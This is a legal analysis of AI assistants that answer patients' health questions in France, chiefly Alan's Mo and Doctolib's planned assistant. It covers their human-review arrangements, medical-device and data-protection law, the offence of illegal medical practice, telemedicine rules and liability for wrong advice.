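# AI that gives patients medical advice in France: regulatory status, health-data duties and liability for errors

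## The services, the parties and the rules

Health services in France, such as insurers' apps and appointment-booking platforms, have begun using conversational AI to answer patients' health questions. No single statute governs these services. The same answer to a patient can fall under both EU law, which regulates the software and the personal data, and French law, which governs who may practise medicine, what doctors must keep secret and who compensates a patient for harm.

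How strict the duties are depends largely on how the law classifies the service, which is disputed. The companies that offer it tend to describe it as health information backed by a medical team. Critics reply that answering a patient's questions about her symptoms is practising medicine, which France reserves for qualified professionals. A product safety specialist would ask whether the software is a medical device. That category extends well beyond scanners and implants, and manufacturers must show that their devices are safe before selling them.

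Suppose a woman opens her insurer's app and types that her left calf has hurt since a long flight. The AI asks whether the calf is swollen or warm. When she says yes, it advises her to see a doctor the same day because she might have a blood clot. The company has now collected data about her health, its software has linked her symptoms to a possible disease, and she has received advice she will probably follow. If the AI had told her to stretch and rest, and she had then suffered a clot in the lung, a court might have to decide who is liable for the harm.

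### Mo, in an insurer's app

Alan, a health insurer founded in Paris in 2016, had 1.1 million members by spring 2026, according to its *2026 Q1 Letter to shareholders* (2026). Since 2020 it has run a chat where members can ask doctors medical questions. It added an AI assistant called Mo to the chat in the summer of 2024 and announced it publicly in November, as HLTH reported in *Alan Unveils AI Health Assistant for 680K Insurance Members* (2024).

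Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, most of them on Alan's staff, describe in *Conversational Medical AI* (2024) how the first version of Mo worked. When a member opened a conversation, Mo restated the concern and asked whether the member wanted to start with the AI or wait for a doctor. Those who chose Mo got replies at once. A general practitioner then had 15 minutes to review each message and could hide it from the patient. Doctors who hid a message had to take over the conversation, and Mo did not rejoin it. When the exchange with Mo ended, the doctor read it through and wrote to the patient to confirm the advice or add to it. Mo was available from 9 am to 11 pm, only for questions addressed to general practitioners, and Alan switched it off in psychological emergencies. Lizée and colleagues write that Mo operated "under the supervision and responsibility" of the chat's doctors, who rated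 95% of its conversations good or excellent in a three-week trial.

Alan's *Mo Beta Program* (2026), the terms of use dated 13 March 2026, no longer provides for a doctor to check every message. Instead, a separate AI system reads each of Mo's replies and sorts it into "no review needed" or "review needed". Only the flagged replies and a random sample of about 0.5% of all Mo's answers go to a health professional. Alan aims to have flagged replies reviewed within 15 minutes between 7 am and midnight, and within three hours during the night. A professional who finds an error can telephone the member or give Mo corrective guidance, which Mo uses to write and send a corrected message.

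So a reply that the filter clears has roughly a 1 in 200 chance of reaching a health professional. Under both versions the patient reads the answer before any human check, but that check was certain in 2024 and depends on the filter in 2026. In the calf example, a doctor would have seen a mistaken "stretch and rest" within 15 minutes in 2024. Under the current terms, a doctor sees it if the filter recognises the danger. Descriptions of Mo from its launch, with a doctor behind each answer, are therefore out of date, and anyone making a legal argument that relies on the doctor's role needs to specify which version they mean. The scale has also changed, as Alan reported in May 2026 that Mo was live for more than 500,000 members in France.

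In its terms, Alan also states that Mo gives no diagnoses, consultations or treatment recommendations and does not replace professional advice. Alan promises information on symptoms and common conditions, guidance tailored to the member, suggestions for self-care, help in finding the right professional, and answers about insurance cover. Mo can draw on earlier conversations and on the age and gender of the people on the policy. If the member gives explicit consent, it can also use the record of past care and reimbursements. It can pass the member on to a chat or video call with a health professional. A disclaimer alone cannot settle whether "see a doctor today, this might be a clot" is guidance or the beginning of a diagnosis, but it carries some weight in medical device law, which starts from the maker's stated purpose for a product.

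### Doctolib's assistant

Doctolib runs the booking platform that many French patients use to find a doctor. It has 50 million users, according to *Vos données Doctolib peuvent servir à un projet d'IA* (Loupia, 2026). Doctolib earns its money mainly by selling software subscriptions to health professionals and institutions.

Doctolib's chief executive, Stanislas Niox-Chateau, announced an assistant for patients on the radio station France Inter in October 2025. The company then planned to offer it free, starting with parents. En-Contact's *Doctolib vs 1Life Healthcare. Ai agents to improve the patient experience ?* (2025), a sceptical piece in a trade magazine, has the most detail on the assistant's medical content. The president of the AFPA, an association of outpatient paediatricians, told the magazine that Doctolib had asked for hundreds of articles by the association's members as a source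 of verified content, as part of a three-year agreement that includes payment. One of the association's paediatricians was helping to test the assistant, which she described as still in beta.

The launch is now due in January 2027, and the assistant is no longer only for parents. Hue's *Doctolib : ordonnances, traitements, rendez-vous* (2026) reports that it will answer patients' health questions and, if they agree, draw on their medical history; unlimited access may cost money, and some terms are still undecided. In late November Doctolib began asking users for two consents, one to keep their health history and one for personalised support that includes the AI. RTL's *Doctolib envoie un mail pour demander votre consentement* (2026) describes these as optional for anyone who only wants to book appointments. What's Up Doc's *Doctolib lance un assistant IA pour les patients* (2026) reports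 that the assistant will answer patients directly and that a doctors' union, the UFML-S, fears it will gradually replace doctors.

Alan already had a medical team answering members' questions when it added an AI to respond first. The doctors on Doctolib's platform are its customers. They have their own practices and patients, and no evident reason to supervise what Doctolib's software tells people. If Doctolib wants a doctor to supervise the answers, it will have to arrange for one.

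### Chatbots outside any health service

Many patients ask a general chatbot instead. *Une IA à la place du médecin ?* (Yophy, 2026) describes turning to AI with health questions as becoming a reflex for many people in France, partly because appointments are hard to get. The AFPA's president told En-Contact that traffic to the association's advice site for parents was falling because families were turning to ChatGPT. The large American companies have noticed the demand. *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni, 2026) reviews five products, including ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect medical records and data from wellness apps.

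The Haute Autorité de santé, the French health authority that issues guidance on the quality of care, published advice to the public on these tools in April 2026. Its *Intelligence artificielle en santé* (2026) treats generative AI as a tool for information and orientation that cannot make a diagnosis. The authority warns that consumer tools, especially free ones, may keep what people type and reuse it for training, and it tells patients never to enter their name, telephone number or social security number.

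A patient cannot follow that last piece of advice inside Mo or Doctolib because the operator already knows who she is. That is part of the service's appeal. The service also carries the name of a company she associates with her care, and sometimes she can reach a doctor in the same app. Data-protection law and product law can also apply to general chatbots, but questions about medical secrecy and a doctor's responsibility arise mainly when the AI is part of a health service. This report considers that case from here on.

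### The parties

The patient is usually also a consumer and, in Alan's case, a policyholder. Mo is open only to adults with an active Alan policy.

The operator is the company that offers the service, here Alan or Doctolib, and each statute has its own name for it. In data-protection law the operator is normally the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. Alan accepts that role for its insurance and health services in its *Politique de confidentialité*. In device and product law, a company that develops software, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name is the manufacturer. The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which puts an AI system on the market, from the deployer, which uses one professionally. A single operator can hold all of these roles, and holding one does not release it from the duties of another.

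Within the Alan group, Alan Tech runs Mo and Alan Insurance holds the members' policies. As an insurer, Alan is subject to the French Insurance Code and to the ACPR, the authority that supervises banks and insurers. The ACPR oversees solvency and fair dealing but has no remit over the quality of medical answers. Mo's terms prohibit using its conversations to set premiums or decide claims.

The doctor may be an employee of the operator or an independent professional under contract. French law generally makes an employer liable for the errors of an employed doctor who stays within the job, whereas independent doctors are liable for their own errors and carry their own insurance. In *Is AI ready for patients?*, its summary of the 2024 trial, Alan said its chat team had 18 doctors but did not give their employment status. The 2026 terms refer to "healthcare professionals", a wider group than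 doctors.

The model supplier is the company whose general AI model the operator builds on. Mo combines several models, using each for the task it does best. In March 2026 Alan listed three GPT models from OpenAI, which it reaches through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, both through Google Cloud. The company that sells access to a model may therefore not be the one that trained it, and the operator may have a contract only with the seller. Microsoft's *Doctolib transforms consultations and doctor-patient relationships with Azure AI* (2024) names OpenAI and Mistral models for a Doctolib tool that summarises consultations for doctors, but Doctolib's assistant for patients may use different ones.

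The last party is the data host, which stores the conversations and records. In France, a company that hosts health data for others needs a certificate known as HDS. Alan uses HDS-certified environments from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, all inside the EU. Microsoft and Google also provide Mo's access to the models. Both are processors in data-protection terms, meaning they handle the data on Alan's behalf, and their contracts bar them from training their own models on members' conversations.

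### The laws and their enforcers

The table sets out what each body of law covers when an AI answers a patient, and who can act on a breach.

| Body of law | What it governs here | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Devices Regulation, 2017/745 (MDR) | Whether the software is a medical device and, if so, what its manufacturer must prove before and after putting it on the market. | The ANSM, the French medicines and devices agency. For devices above the lowest risk class, an independent notified body checks the product before sale. |
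| EU AI Act, 2024/1689 | Duties of those who supply or use AI systems, which rise with the risk. The strictest, short of a ban, apply to "high-risk" systems. | The European Commission for general-purpose models. National authorities for the systems that operators build on them. |
| General Data Protection Regulation, 2016/679 (GDPR), and the French Data Protection Act of 1978 | Whether and how the operator may collect, use, share and keep what the patient types. | The CNIL, the French data-protection authority, which can impose fines. |
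| Public Health Code | Who may practise medicine, the patient's rights, medical secrecy and the hosting of health data. | Prosecutors and the criminal courts for offences such as unlawful practice. Regional health agencies inspect care providers. |
| Medical ethics code | The individual doctor's duties, including independence, competence and secrecy. | The Ordre des médecins, the doctors' professional body, through disciplinary chambers that can suspend doctors or strike them off. |
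| Civil Code | Compensation for harm, whether from a fault, a broken contract or a defective product. | The civil courts, when the injured patient or the family sues. |

Some of these authorities have power over only some of the parties. The Ordre can discipline the doctor who reviewed a reply about the calf, but not Alan, Doctolib or OpenAI. The ANSM can act against a manufacturer whose device is unsafe, but it does not compensate the patient. To get compensation, she has to settle or go to court, where the Civil Code applies alongside a special rule in the Public Health Code on faults by health professionals.

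Complying with one law does not ensure compliance with the others. The MDR expressly leaves national rules on the organisation and delivery of health care unchanged, so an assistant could pass every device check and still raise the question of whether someone is practising medicine without a licence. Having a qualified doctor behind each answer would not exempt the software from device law either.

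EU law comes in two main forms, and the form affects when rules take effect. A regulation applies directly in every member state, without a French statute, and prevails over any French rule that conflicts with it. The MDR, the AI Act and the GDPR are all regulations. France must still take some steps under them, such as naming authorities, and sometimes a regulation lets France add its own rules. The GDPR does so for health data, which is one reason French law in that area is stricter than the EU text alone.

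A directive, by contrast, sets a result that each member state must write into its own law by a deadline. Until France has done so, a patient who sues a private company must generally rely on existing French law rather than on the directive itself. Once the deadline has passed, the courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and explicitly includes software. Its deadline is 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Mo was in use well before then, and Doctolib's assistant is due a few weeks after.

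## The operators' view: the AI informs and a doctor answers for the advice

Alan and Doctolib both describe their assistants as a source of health information inside a service where patients can already reach a doctor. The case for that description has three premises: anyone may give general health information; the patient chooses the AI and can ask for a doctor instead; and a doctor then confirms or corrects what the AI wrote, so the patient ends up with a doctor's advice. If all three hold, the AI makes an existing medical service faster without changing the service's legal nature.

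### Information, choice and a doctor in reserve

Anyone can publish a page explaining that pain, warmth and swelling in one calf after a long flight can be signs of a blood clot. This requires no medical licence, and newspapers and patient charities do it often. In the operators' view, a chatbot that finds such a page and puts it into plain words only makes it easier to use. Alan's promise of general information fits this view, since Mo draws on public medical resources and on content that Alan has approved. Doctolib took a similar position in its recent email to users. *Doctolib va lancer une IA qui donne des conseils médicaux* (Bernard, 2026) reports that the company wants the assistant to help people prepare for a consultation, understand a treatment or get an answer to a health question. Doctolib adds that the assistant replaces neither a diagnosis nor a prescription.

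The Haute Autorité de santé (HAS) comes close to the operators' view. In its patient leaflet, dated April 2026 and published in June, HAS rules out diagnosis by AI but tells readers that precise questions can get them hypotheses about their symptoms or test results. An operator can therefore argue that "this might be a clot, see a doctor today" is a hypothesis plus a referral, which is roughly what HAS expects these tools to produce. However, the leaflet is public advice and does not define diagnosis for legal purposes.

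The operators draw their line between guidance and diagnosis. An answer may concern one person's body as long as it does not tell her what she has or what to take. This is a much finer line than one between general and personal answers. Alan's terms offer "personalized guidance", and Villeronce, a researcher at Alan, writes in *Researching AI products* (2025) that members have shared skin pictures and lab results with Mo, and that one anxious member asked it to make sense of a radiology report. In the calf example, the AI asked about swelling and warmth, and its advice depended on the patient's reply.

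The operators have some evidence for the second premise. During Alan's 2024 trial, patients started with Mo in 81% of the conversations where they had the choice, even though they had come to talk to a doctor. Alan asked for their explicit consent and clearly marked which messages came from the AI. Doctolib's users can still book appointments without accepting the assistant. But the patients in Alan's trial chose an AI whose every message a doctor would check within 15 minutes, so the 81% does not show how many would choose the current version if they knew how review now works. Villeronce also reports that members trust Alan because they know doctors help to produce its content, and that this trust "gives Mo legitimacy from the first interaction". Someone who chooses Mo partly because of the doctors has not clearly agreed to an answer that no doctor will see.

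The operators' best practical argument is that many patients would consult an AI anyway. *Diagnostic contesté, traitement refusé* (Le Quotidien du Médecin, 2026) reports a survey by Acsel, a French digital-economy association, in which half of French people, and 82% of those under 35, used AI for health questions. Some did so instead of seeing a doctor. A person who is going to ask an AI anyway is probably better off with one that can refer her to a professional. Mo does refer people, and according to Villeronce it accounts for 30% of the traffic to Alan's teleconsultations. That figure doesn't show how many members needed a doctor but never received the suggestion to see one.

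The first and third premises are hard to reconcile. General information needs no doctor behind it, so if Alan wants a professional to check an answer because it could harm a particular member, the answer is more than general information. Careful publishers also ask doctors to review their health pages, but those doctors review a page once for all its readers. Alan's professional reads one member's whole conversation and may telephone her about it, which looks much more like care. Closer supervision protects the patient better, but it also makes it harder to defend calling the answers "information".

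### What French rules ask of the professional

The main French provision on AI in care is Article L4001-3 of the Public Health Code, which the bioethics law of 2 August 2021 introduced. According to the unofficial translation in French Business Law's *Article L4001-3 of the French Public Health Code*, it applies only when a healthcare professional chooses to prevent, diagnose or treat illness with the help of a medical device whose algorithm has learned from massive data. The professional must make sure that the patient knows about this use and, where appropriate, the resulting interpretation.

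The professionals must also know that the device processes data in this way and have access to the patient's data and the results. The designers must make sure that users can understand how the algorithm works. The health minister is to specify by order, after consulting HAS and the CNIL, which devices the article covers.

The limit to medical devices was deliberate. An amendment to the bill in the Assemblée nationale proposed it to make the scope precise and tied the duty to the patient's medical care. HAS repeats the limit in its scoping note *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d’IA en contexte de soins* (2025).

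Mo's language models did learn from massive data, but it is doubtful that the other conditions are met. If the operators are right that the assistant only informs, there is no act of diagnosis or treatment. They would add that there is no medical device either, which depends on device law. Even if they are wrong on both points, one must still identify the professional who decided to use Mo. Alan developed Mo and says it then presented it to the doctors on its chat team. The patient decided to start a conversation with it, and the doctor who opened that conversation ten minutes later decided only how to respond.

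One can argue the opposite for the 2024 version. A doctor who read Mo's exchange with a patient and then confirmed its advice was relying on Mo's questions and conclusions, and a court could see that as using the tool for an act of care. The argument does not work for a reply that Alan's filter clears today, because no professional handles it and so no one owes the duty.

The patient may not lose much information as a result, since she already knows that she is talking to an AI. But she lacks a French rule that puts a professional between the AI's answer and her decision. The article contains duties to inform, to give access and to explain, but it does not oblige anyone to approve an AI's answer before the patient reads it. Commentators sometimes describe it as though it were the missing rule. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Quelle responsabilité pour le médecin*, the lawyer Cécile Théard-Jallu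 summarises its aim as keeping humans in control of the machine and at the heart of the decision, a principle known in France as the "human guarantee".

Official guidance for professionals assumes that a professional is present and making the decisions. One of the four guidelines in HAS's *Initial key guiding principles for the use of generative AI in healthcare* (2025) is to check AI-generated content. A regional guide, ADN Ouest's *IA générative guide pratique à destination des professionnels de santé* (2025), advises professionals to use only certified medical devices when the purpose is medical, and to tell the patient beforehand. It treats doctors or their institution as legally responsible for the final decision when generative AI offers a recommendation or diagnosis. This makes sense in a doctor's surgery, where the doctor makes the final decision, but in Mo's chat the patient decides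 whether to stretch, wait or go to hospital.

HAS's leaflet for patients, which is closer to the situation in the app, advises them to share what the AI told them with the professionals who care for them, who can confirm it, correct it or add nuance. Under Alan's 2024 arrangement, patients got much the same check without having to ask. Under the 2026 terms, a member who receives an unflagged answer has to seek that check herself, for example by asking Mo to transfer her to the chat with Alan's health professionals.

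HAS and the CNIL have also been preparing joint guidance on AI in care. Their working draft, HAS's *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins* (2026), is dated 16 February and was open for public consultation from 5 March to 16 April. The CNIL's consultation form (2026) lists twelve sheets, including one each on patient information and consent, automated decisions and human control, and generative AI. The two authorities planned a final recommendation for the second quarter of 2026, according to Mondaq's *The CNIL and the French National Authority for Health join forces*. In late October, What's Up Doc's *IA en consultation* (2026) still described HAS, the Ordre des médecins and patients' representatives as beginning to set the rules.

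The draft guide concerns health professionals and the organisations where they work, so it could be relevant to the professionals who review Mo's answers, and perhaps to Alan's medical service. It is less clear how the guide applies to a technology company whose software answers a patient without a professional involved. An operator that relies on "a doctor answers for it" would benefit from reading the sheet on human control as if it applied to its own service.

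### When the doctor looks

The third premise depends heavily on when a doctor reviews the AI's answer. The doctor can do so before the patient reads it, a few minutes afterwards, or only if the answer is picked for a sample.

If a doctor reviews each reply before it goes out, the AI writes a draft and the doctor decides whether to send it. The patient then receives a doctor's advice, and the doctor can answer for it much as for a letter that a secretary has typed. Neither version of Mo has worked like this. Patients would lose the instant reply, which is much of the appeal, and the operator would need a doctor to review every message. The operator would also have to stop calling the replies information, because a doctor would be advising a patient.

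Under Alan's 2024 arrangement, a doctor read the conversation a few minutes after the patient did. Lizée and colleagues' claim that the doctors were responsible for Mo fairly described a finished conversation, which a doctor had read through and confirmed, but was less accurate for the minutes before the doctor arrived. Researchers would have to measure how many errors doctors catch in this kind of review, and the courts would have to decide what the reviewing doctor is liable for.

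Random sampling helps the operator monitor the system but does very little for the individual patient. Suppose that Mo makes the same mistake repeatedly, that the filter misses it every time, and that Alan's random sample picks each answer with a probability of 0.5%. The chance that a professional has seen at least one of *n* such answers is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which reaches one half at about 140 answers. Sampling would therefore probably expose a common fault eventually, and Alan could fix it for future members. By then, well over a hundred people could have received the wrong advice, nearly all without a correction.

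The 2026 terms combine this sample with later review of the answers that the filter flags. A professional, not necessarily a doctor, checks each flagged answer and intervenes if it endangers the member or contains an inaccuracy that cannot be left uncorrected. When the correction comes in the chat, Mo writes it. The terms do not provide for the professional to approve the final wording, so the member may read the AI's version of what the professional meant.

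The claim that a doctor answers for the advice is therefore fully true only if the doctor looks at it before the patient does. For Mo in 2024, it was true of the advice as it stood once the doctor had closed the conversation, but it is not true of a reply that the filter clears in 2026. Alan can fairly claim that health professionals supervise the system. That has some value, but it is a claim about answers on average, not about the particular answer a patient received.

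Doctolib has published less about its arrangements. Bernard reports that carers helped design the assistant and that the company has been testing it for several months with 400,000 users, but mentions no medical check on individual answers. If Doctolib launches in January without such a check, its argument will have to rest on the first two premises, information and choice.

### The patient who acts first

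Suppose the woman with the painful calf writes in and the AI wrongly tells her to stretch and rest. If a doctor had to approve the message first, it would probably never reach her. Under the 2024 arrangement, she reads it at once, and the doctor has fifteen minutes to hide it and tell her to get the leg examined. That delay will rarely matter with a suspected clot in the leg, provided she sees the correction, but she may have put her phone away by then. She may also have asked for a doctor herself or mentioned the leg to a friend who is a nurse, but neither can be assumed.

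If she writes at two in the morning, Mo will answer under the current terms. In the 2024 trial it was closed at that hour and could not have misled her. If the filter flags the reply, a professional should review it by five and can phone her if the danger seems to require it. If the filter clears the reply, she will be left believing that her leg needs rest, and most likely nobody at Alan will ever read the exchange.

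For some advice, even a fifteen-minute wait for a doctor's review is too long. If a man asks whether he can safely take another dose of a painkiller and the AI wrongly says yes, he may swallow the tablets straight away. A doctor who spots the mistake ten minutes later can tell him to call for help but cannot undo the dose. Patients are quite likely to act before the review because they respond quickly to Mo. In the 2024 trial, Alan found that 57% of their replies to it came in under a minute. These patients were sending messages, not taking medicine, but the figure shows how soon they read and respond to an answer.

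The operators can reasonably reply that later review by a doctor is better than none. Bad advice from a search engine or a relative usually goes uncorrected, and most questions to a medical chat are not so urgent that a short delay does harm. This is a good argument for offering the service, but a doctor is still not the source of advice that the patient followed before any doctor knew of it.

Alan's 2026 terms put that risk on the member, who "assumes all risks associated with reliance on information provided by Mo" and agrees not to delay seeking professional advice because of its answers. Alan also disclaims responsibility for decisions that members make based on those answers. It remains liable for death or injury that it causes through gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and for anything else for which French law does not let it exclude liability. A court may not give these clauses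 much effect. But if a patient has acted on a reply that nobody reviewed, an operator will have trouble defending both its public statement that a doctor answers for the advice and its contract term that the member relies on it at her own risk.

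## The opposing view: answering patients is the practice of medicine

Critics judge these services by the answers patients receive, whatever the operator calls those answers. In their view, software does a doctor's work if it asks a woman about her calf and uses her replies to tell her what may be wrong and what to do. In France, anyone who habitually does that work without a medical qualification commits a criminal offence.

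### What doctors' organisations have said

The Union française pour une médecine libre (UFML-S) objected to Doctolib's assistant in early December 2026. What's Up Doc summed up the union's fear of gradual replacement as "medicine without doctors". This is more a worry about the profession's future than an accusation of a crime. The worry is plausible, since the Acsel survey found that some people already ask an AI instead of seeing a doctor.

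The union also has an unusually direct route to court. According to French Business Law's *Article L4161-4 of the French Public Health Code*, doctors and the unions concerned can summon a suspected illegal practitioner before the criminal court without waiting for a prosecutor. The UFML-S could try this against Doctolib soon after the launch if it collected enough of the assistant's answers as evidence.

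The Ordre des médecins has been less direct. *Télémédecine* (2026), the latest report on remote care from its national council (Conseil national de l'Ordre des médecins), does not discuss assistants that answer patients. It mentions AI only in connection with photographs of skin. The council complains that AI warnings force dermatologists to see harmless lesions urgently, while some patients with malignant ones are falsely reassured. In the July-August 2026 issue of its magazine, the council protested against any dilution or bypassing of the doctor's role, but it was discussing the growing powers of other health professions. Stéphane Oustric of the Ordre told Le Quotidien du Médecin that AI is ultimately a service to patients, though he was talking about doctors adopting it.

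Readers therefore have to infer the Ordre's view of AI assistants from its strict rules for human doctors. The telemedicine report calls remote care a degraded form of practice, acceptable only as an occasional supplement to seeing patients in person. Since the Ordre has these reservations about video calls with qualified doctors, it is unlikely to welcome written exchanges that involve no doctor.

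### The elements of the offence

Article L4161-1 of the Public Health Code defines the illegal practice of medicine. *Exercice illégal* (2020), from the dentists' professional body, the Ordre national des chirurgiens-dentistes, breaks the parallel offence in dentistry into three elements that also work for medicine: an act reserved for the profession, the lack of the required title, and habitual practice.

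The dispute is mostly about whether answering patients is an act the article covers. The article applies to anyone who "takes part" in establishing a diagnosis or treating an illness, real or supposed, through personal acts, spoken or written consultations, or "any other process". A written exchange can therefore be enough, and so can contributing to a diagnosis that somebody else completes. The article does not define diagnosis.

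Mo's question about whether the calf is swollen or warm helps tell a clot from a strained muscle, just as it would in a doctor's office. An operator can plausibly call "See a doctor today, this might be a clot" a referral, because it names a possible disease but leaves the conclusion to someone else. "Stretch and rest" is harder to defend because it recommends a treatment and makes sense only if a clot is unlikely, which implies a conclusion about what the patient has. The critics' case is strongest when the AI reassures patients, which is also when they are least likely to see a doctor.

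Habit would be easy to prove, because French courts generally require only a second act, and a service on Mo's scale meets that requirement immediately. The lack of a title is just as clear, because neither software nor a company can hold a medical diploma.

Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone was harmed. An operator could not avoid conviction by proving that its AI gives better advice than the average general practitioner, and a correct answer about the calf could be used as evidence against it as much as a wrong one.

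A doctor's involvement does not necessarily help either, because the offence can occur "even in the presence of a doctor". In its commentary on the ethics code, *Article 30 (article R.4127-30 du code de la santé publique)*, the Conseil national de l'Ordre des médecins adds that working "under medical control" does not remove the offence and that a doctor who goes along with it is an accomplice. This is a problem for operators whose main defence is that a doctor answers for the advice. They can reply that the commentary concerns doctors who cover for unqualified people, not a doctor who uses software to reach her own conclusion. But that reply works only if the conclusion really is hers, and it is much weaker when the patient has already received an AI answer that the doctor has not seen.

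A further difficulty is that Alan's current terms don't require the professional who reviews a flagged reply to be a doctor. According to the telemedicine report, other health professionals are practising illegally if they make a medical diagnosis, whether before or after seeking a doctor's opinion remotely. The statute exempts nurses who act as a doctor's assistants, so a nurse who passes doubtful replies to a doctor should be safe, but one who decides alone that a member's rash is shingles and has Mo tell him may not be.

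### Whether a company can commit it through software

The maximum penalty for an individual is two years in prison and a fine of €30,000. Software is not a person in French law, so a prosecutor would have to charge the operator or the people who run it. Article 121-2 of the Criminal Code makes a company liable for offences that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf. A company's maximum fine is five times an individual's, here €150,000.

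The prosecutor would probably argue that Alan takes part in each diagnosis through "any other process", because it chose the models, decided what Mo may discuss and sends the answers under its own brand. Alan could answer that none of its directors took part in a diagnosis, since nobody at the company knew of the woman with the painful calf.

The case might then depend on intent, which French law requires for an offence of this seriousness. Alan's statement that Mo gives no diagnoses is some evidence that the company did not mean it to give them. That evidence weakens over time if Alan's professionals keep finding diagnoses in the flagged replies and random sample they read, and the company changes nothing. Its managers could then hardly claim that they did not know. The review makes the service safer, but a prosecutor could also use its records to show what the company knew.

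The examples in the Ordre's commentary are all human, including nurses and physiotherapists who exceed their powers and the German *Heilpraktiker*, healers who may treat patients without a medical degree. The commentary cites a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice from 11 July 2002, case C-294/00, that allows a member state to reserve diagnosis and the prescribing of treatment for doctors to protect public health. An operator therefore could not defeat a French prosecution just by pointing out that another EU country allows its service. A briefing from the Ministère de la Santé contrasts France, where care outside the medical framework is illegal practice, with northern Europe, where anyone may offer care except for certain acts reserved for doctors.

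### Telemedicine requires a human professional

An operator might hope to bring its AI under France's detailed rules for practising medicine remotely. Article L6316-1 of the Public Health Code defines telemedicine as remote medical practice that puts a "medical professional" in contact with a patient or with other professionals. In the code, that term means doctors, dentists and midwives. The wording comes from *Amendement n° AS1612*, by the deputy Thomas Mesnier (2019). AP-HP, Paris's public hospital group, likewise describes telemedicine as an exclusively medical practice in *L'exercice de la télésanté dans le cadre de la Covid-19* (2020).

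Article R6316-1 lists five acts of telemedicine. An AI reply does not amount to any of them by itself.

| Act | What it involves | Why an AI reply falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Teleconsultation | A medical professional gives a patient a consultation at a distance. | No professional gives the consultation. |
| Tele-expertise | A professional asks one or more medical professionals for an opinion on a patient's case. | The patient asks the question, and no medical professional gives an opinion. |
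| Medical telemonitoring | A medical professional interprets the data needed to follow a patient. | Machines may record and send the data, but a professional must interpret them. |
| Medical teleassistance | A medical professional helps another health professional during a procedure. | There is no procedure and no professional to help. |
| Medical response by a dispatch service | A doctor responds to people who call the emergency or out-of-hours service. | The assistant is not part of that service, and no doctor responds. |

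Telecare, a separate category, has the same limit. It connects patients with pharmacists or medical auxiliaries, such as physiotherapists, according to French Business Law's *Article L6316-2 of the French Public Health Code*.

The dispatch service is probably the critics' best comparison. A caller describes symptoms, answers questions and learns whether to stay at home, see a doctor or wait for an ambulance. Mo does much the same in writing. French law counts the dispatch doctor's response as a medical act even when the doctor only advises the caller where to go, which makes it harder to argue that such guidance is not medicine. But the comparison is limited because callers first speak to trained call handlers who are not doctors, and nobody accuses those handlers of practising illegally.

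Doctors who practise telemedicine must decide whether remote care suits the patient, identify her, have access to the health data they need and write a report in her file. The Ordre also insists on live audio and video for a teleconsultation. By that standard, even Alan's written chat with a human doctor would not qualify as a teleconsultation.

The public health insurer pays for a teleconsultation only under further conditions. The patient's regular doctor should normally have referred her, remote and in-person appointments should alternate, and the doctor should practise nearby. *Fiche A.14.1 Teleconsultation*, from the federation of patient associations France Assos Santé, lists patients in areas short of doctors among the exceptions to the local rule. Doctors working under the national agreement with the insurer may do at most 20% of their work remotely, or 40% if they are psychiatrists.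 The insurer covers what a doctor prescribes in a teleconsultation only if doctor and patient have spoken by video or telephone. These rules give the state little control over an AI that neither prescribes nor bills the insurer.

A company also needs approval from the health ministry to employ doctors for teleconsultations that the public insurer reimburses (Articles L4081-1 and following of the Public Health Code). It must show that its information systems are secure and that it complies with data-protection law. It must have an internal medical committee to uphold the ethics rules and report every year to the Ordre and the ministry. The ministry can suspend or withdraw approval for serious breaches, and financial penalties can reach €1,000 a day.

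The approval regime for teleconsultation applies because the company employs doctors. A company whose software answers patients alone provides no teleconsultation, so it doesn't need this approval. Critics can fairly call it perverse that a company needs permission only if it involves a doctor. Operators may conclude instead that lawmakers never regarded the software's answers as medicine. But the telemedicine rules can't settle whether they are, because those rules govern only how professionals work at a distance. Whether anyone else's answers are lawful still depends on Article L4161-1.

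### Independence and commerce

Critics also object to who provides the advice. Article R4127-5 of the ethics code forbids doctors to give up their professional independence in any form, and Article R4127-19 forbids them to practise medicine as a trade. Under Article R4127-97, an employed doctor may not accept pay linked to output if it would compromise her independence or the quality of care.

The Ordre applies these rules to contracts between doctors and teleconsultation companies. It expects doctors' pay to be mostly fixed, with no clause that rewards output. A company that paid its reviewing doctors for each AI conversation they approved would have trouble meeting these expectations. The Ordre regrets that commercial companies can employ doctors for teleconsultations at all, and it considers any practice driven by commercial logic a breach of professional ethics.

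Companies that offer AI assistants have commercial interests in them. What's Up Doc's *Doctolib s'allie au géant Nvidia pour développer ses assistants IA* (2026) reports that the American chipmaker Nvidia has bought a stake in Doctolib, for an undisclosed sum, to speed up development of its assistants for patients and professionals. Doctolib may also charge for unlimited use. Alan, as an insurer, may have to pay towards an appointment that its own AI, Mo, recommends. That does not prove that Mo steers members away from doctors, and its referrals to Alan's teleconsultations suggest that it doesn't.

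The critics' point holds even if both companies behave well. The Ordre could strike off a doctor who let an insurer's costs influence her advice, but it has no such power over Alan or Doctolib if an AI's advice is influenced in the same way.

### The operators' reply

The operators can answer that lawmakers wrote the offence for human impostors. Article 111-4 of the Criminal Code requires courts to interpret criminal law strictly, and it makes little sense to test whether a product holds a diploma when it could never hold one. If lacking a diploma is enough, the critics' reading could also cover every online symptom checker. It might even cover the HIV self-tests that French pharmacies have sold since 2015, which give people a result about a serious disease without a doctor present.

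EU device law supports this reply. It expressly counts software for diagnosis as a medical device, and it lets manufacturers make some devices for patients to use themselves. It would be strange for the EU to create a legal way to market such software if offering it to patients were a crime in France.

Critics reply that a self-test measures one thing, whereas an assistant asks questions, weighs the replies and advises, which is close to the "written consultations" in the statute. They add that the MDR leaves member states free to decide that only certain professionals may use certain devices. But France would have to find that restriction in Article L4161-1, a general text that does not mention software, and a criminal court might hesitate to read it so broadly. A conviction for a plain referral therefore seems unlikely, but the risk is real for an assistant that regularly tells patients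 that their condition is not serious and how to treat it.

Alan also cannot easily claim the protection of device law's rules for diagnostic software. Those rules apply to products whose manufacturers have declared a medical purpose and shown that the product is safe for it, and Alan maintains that Mo gives no diagnoses.

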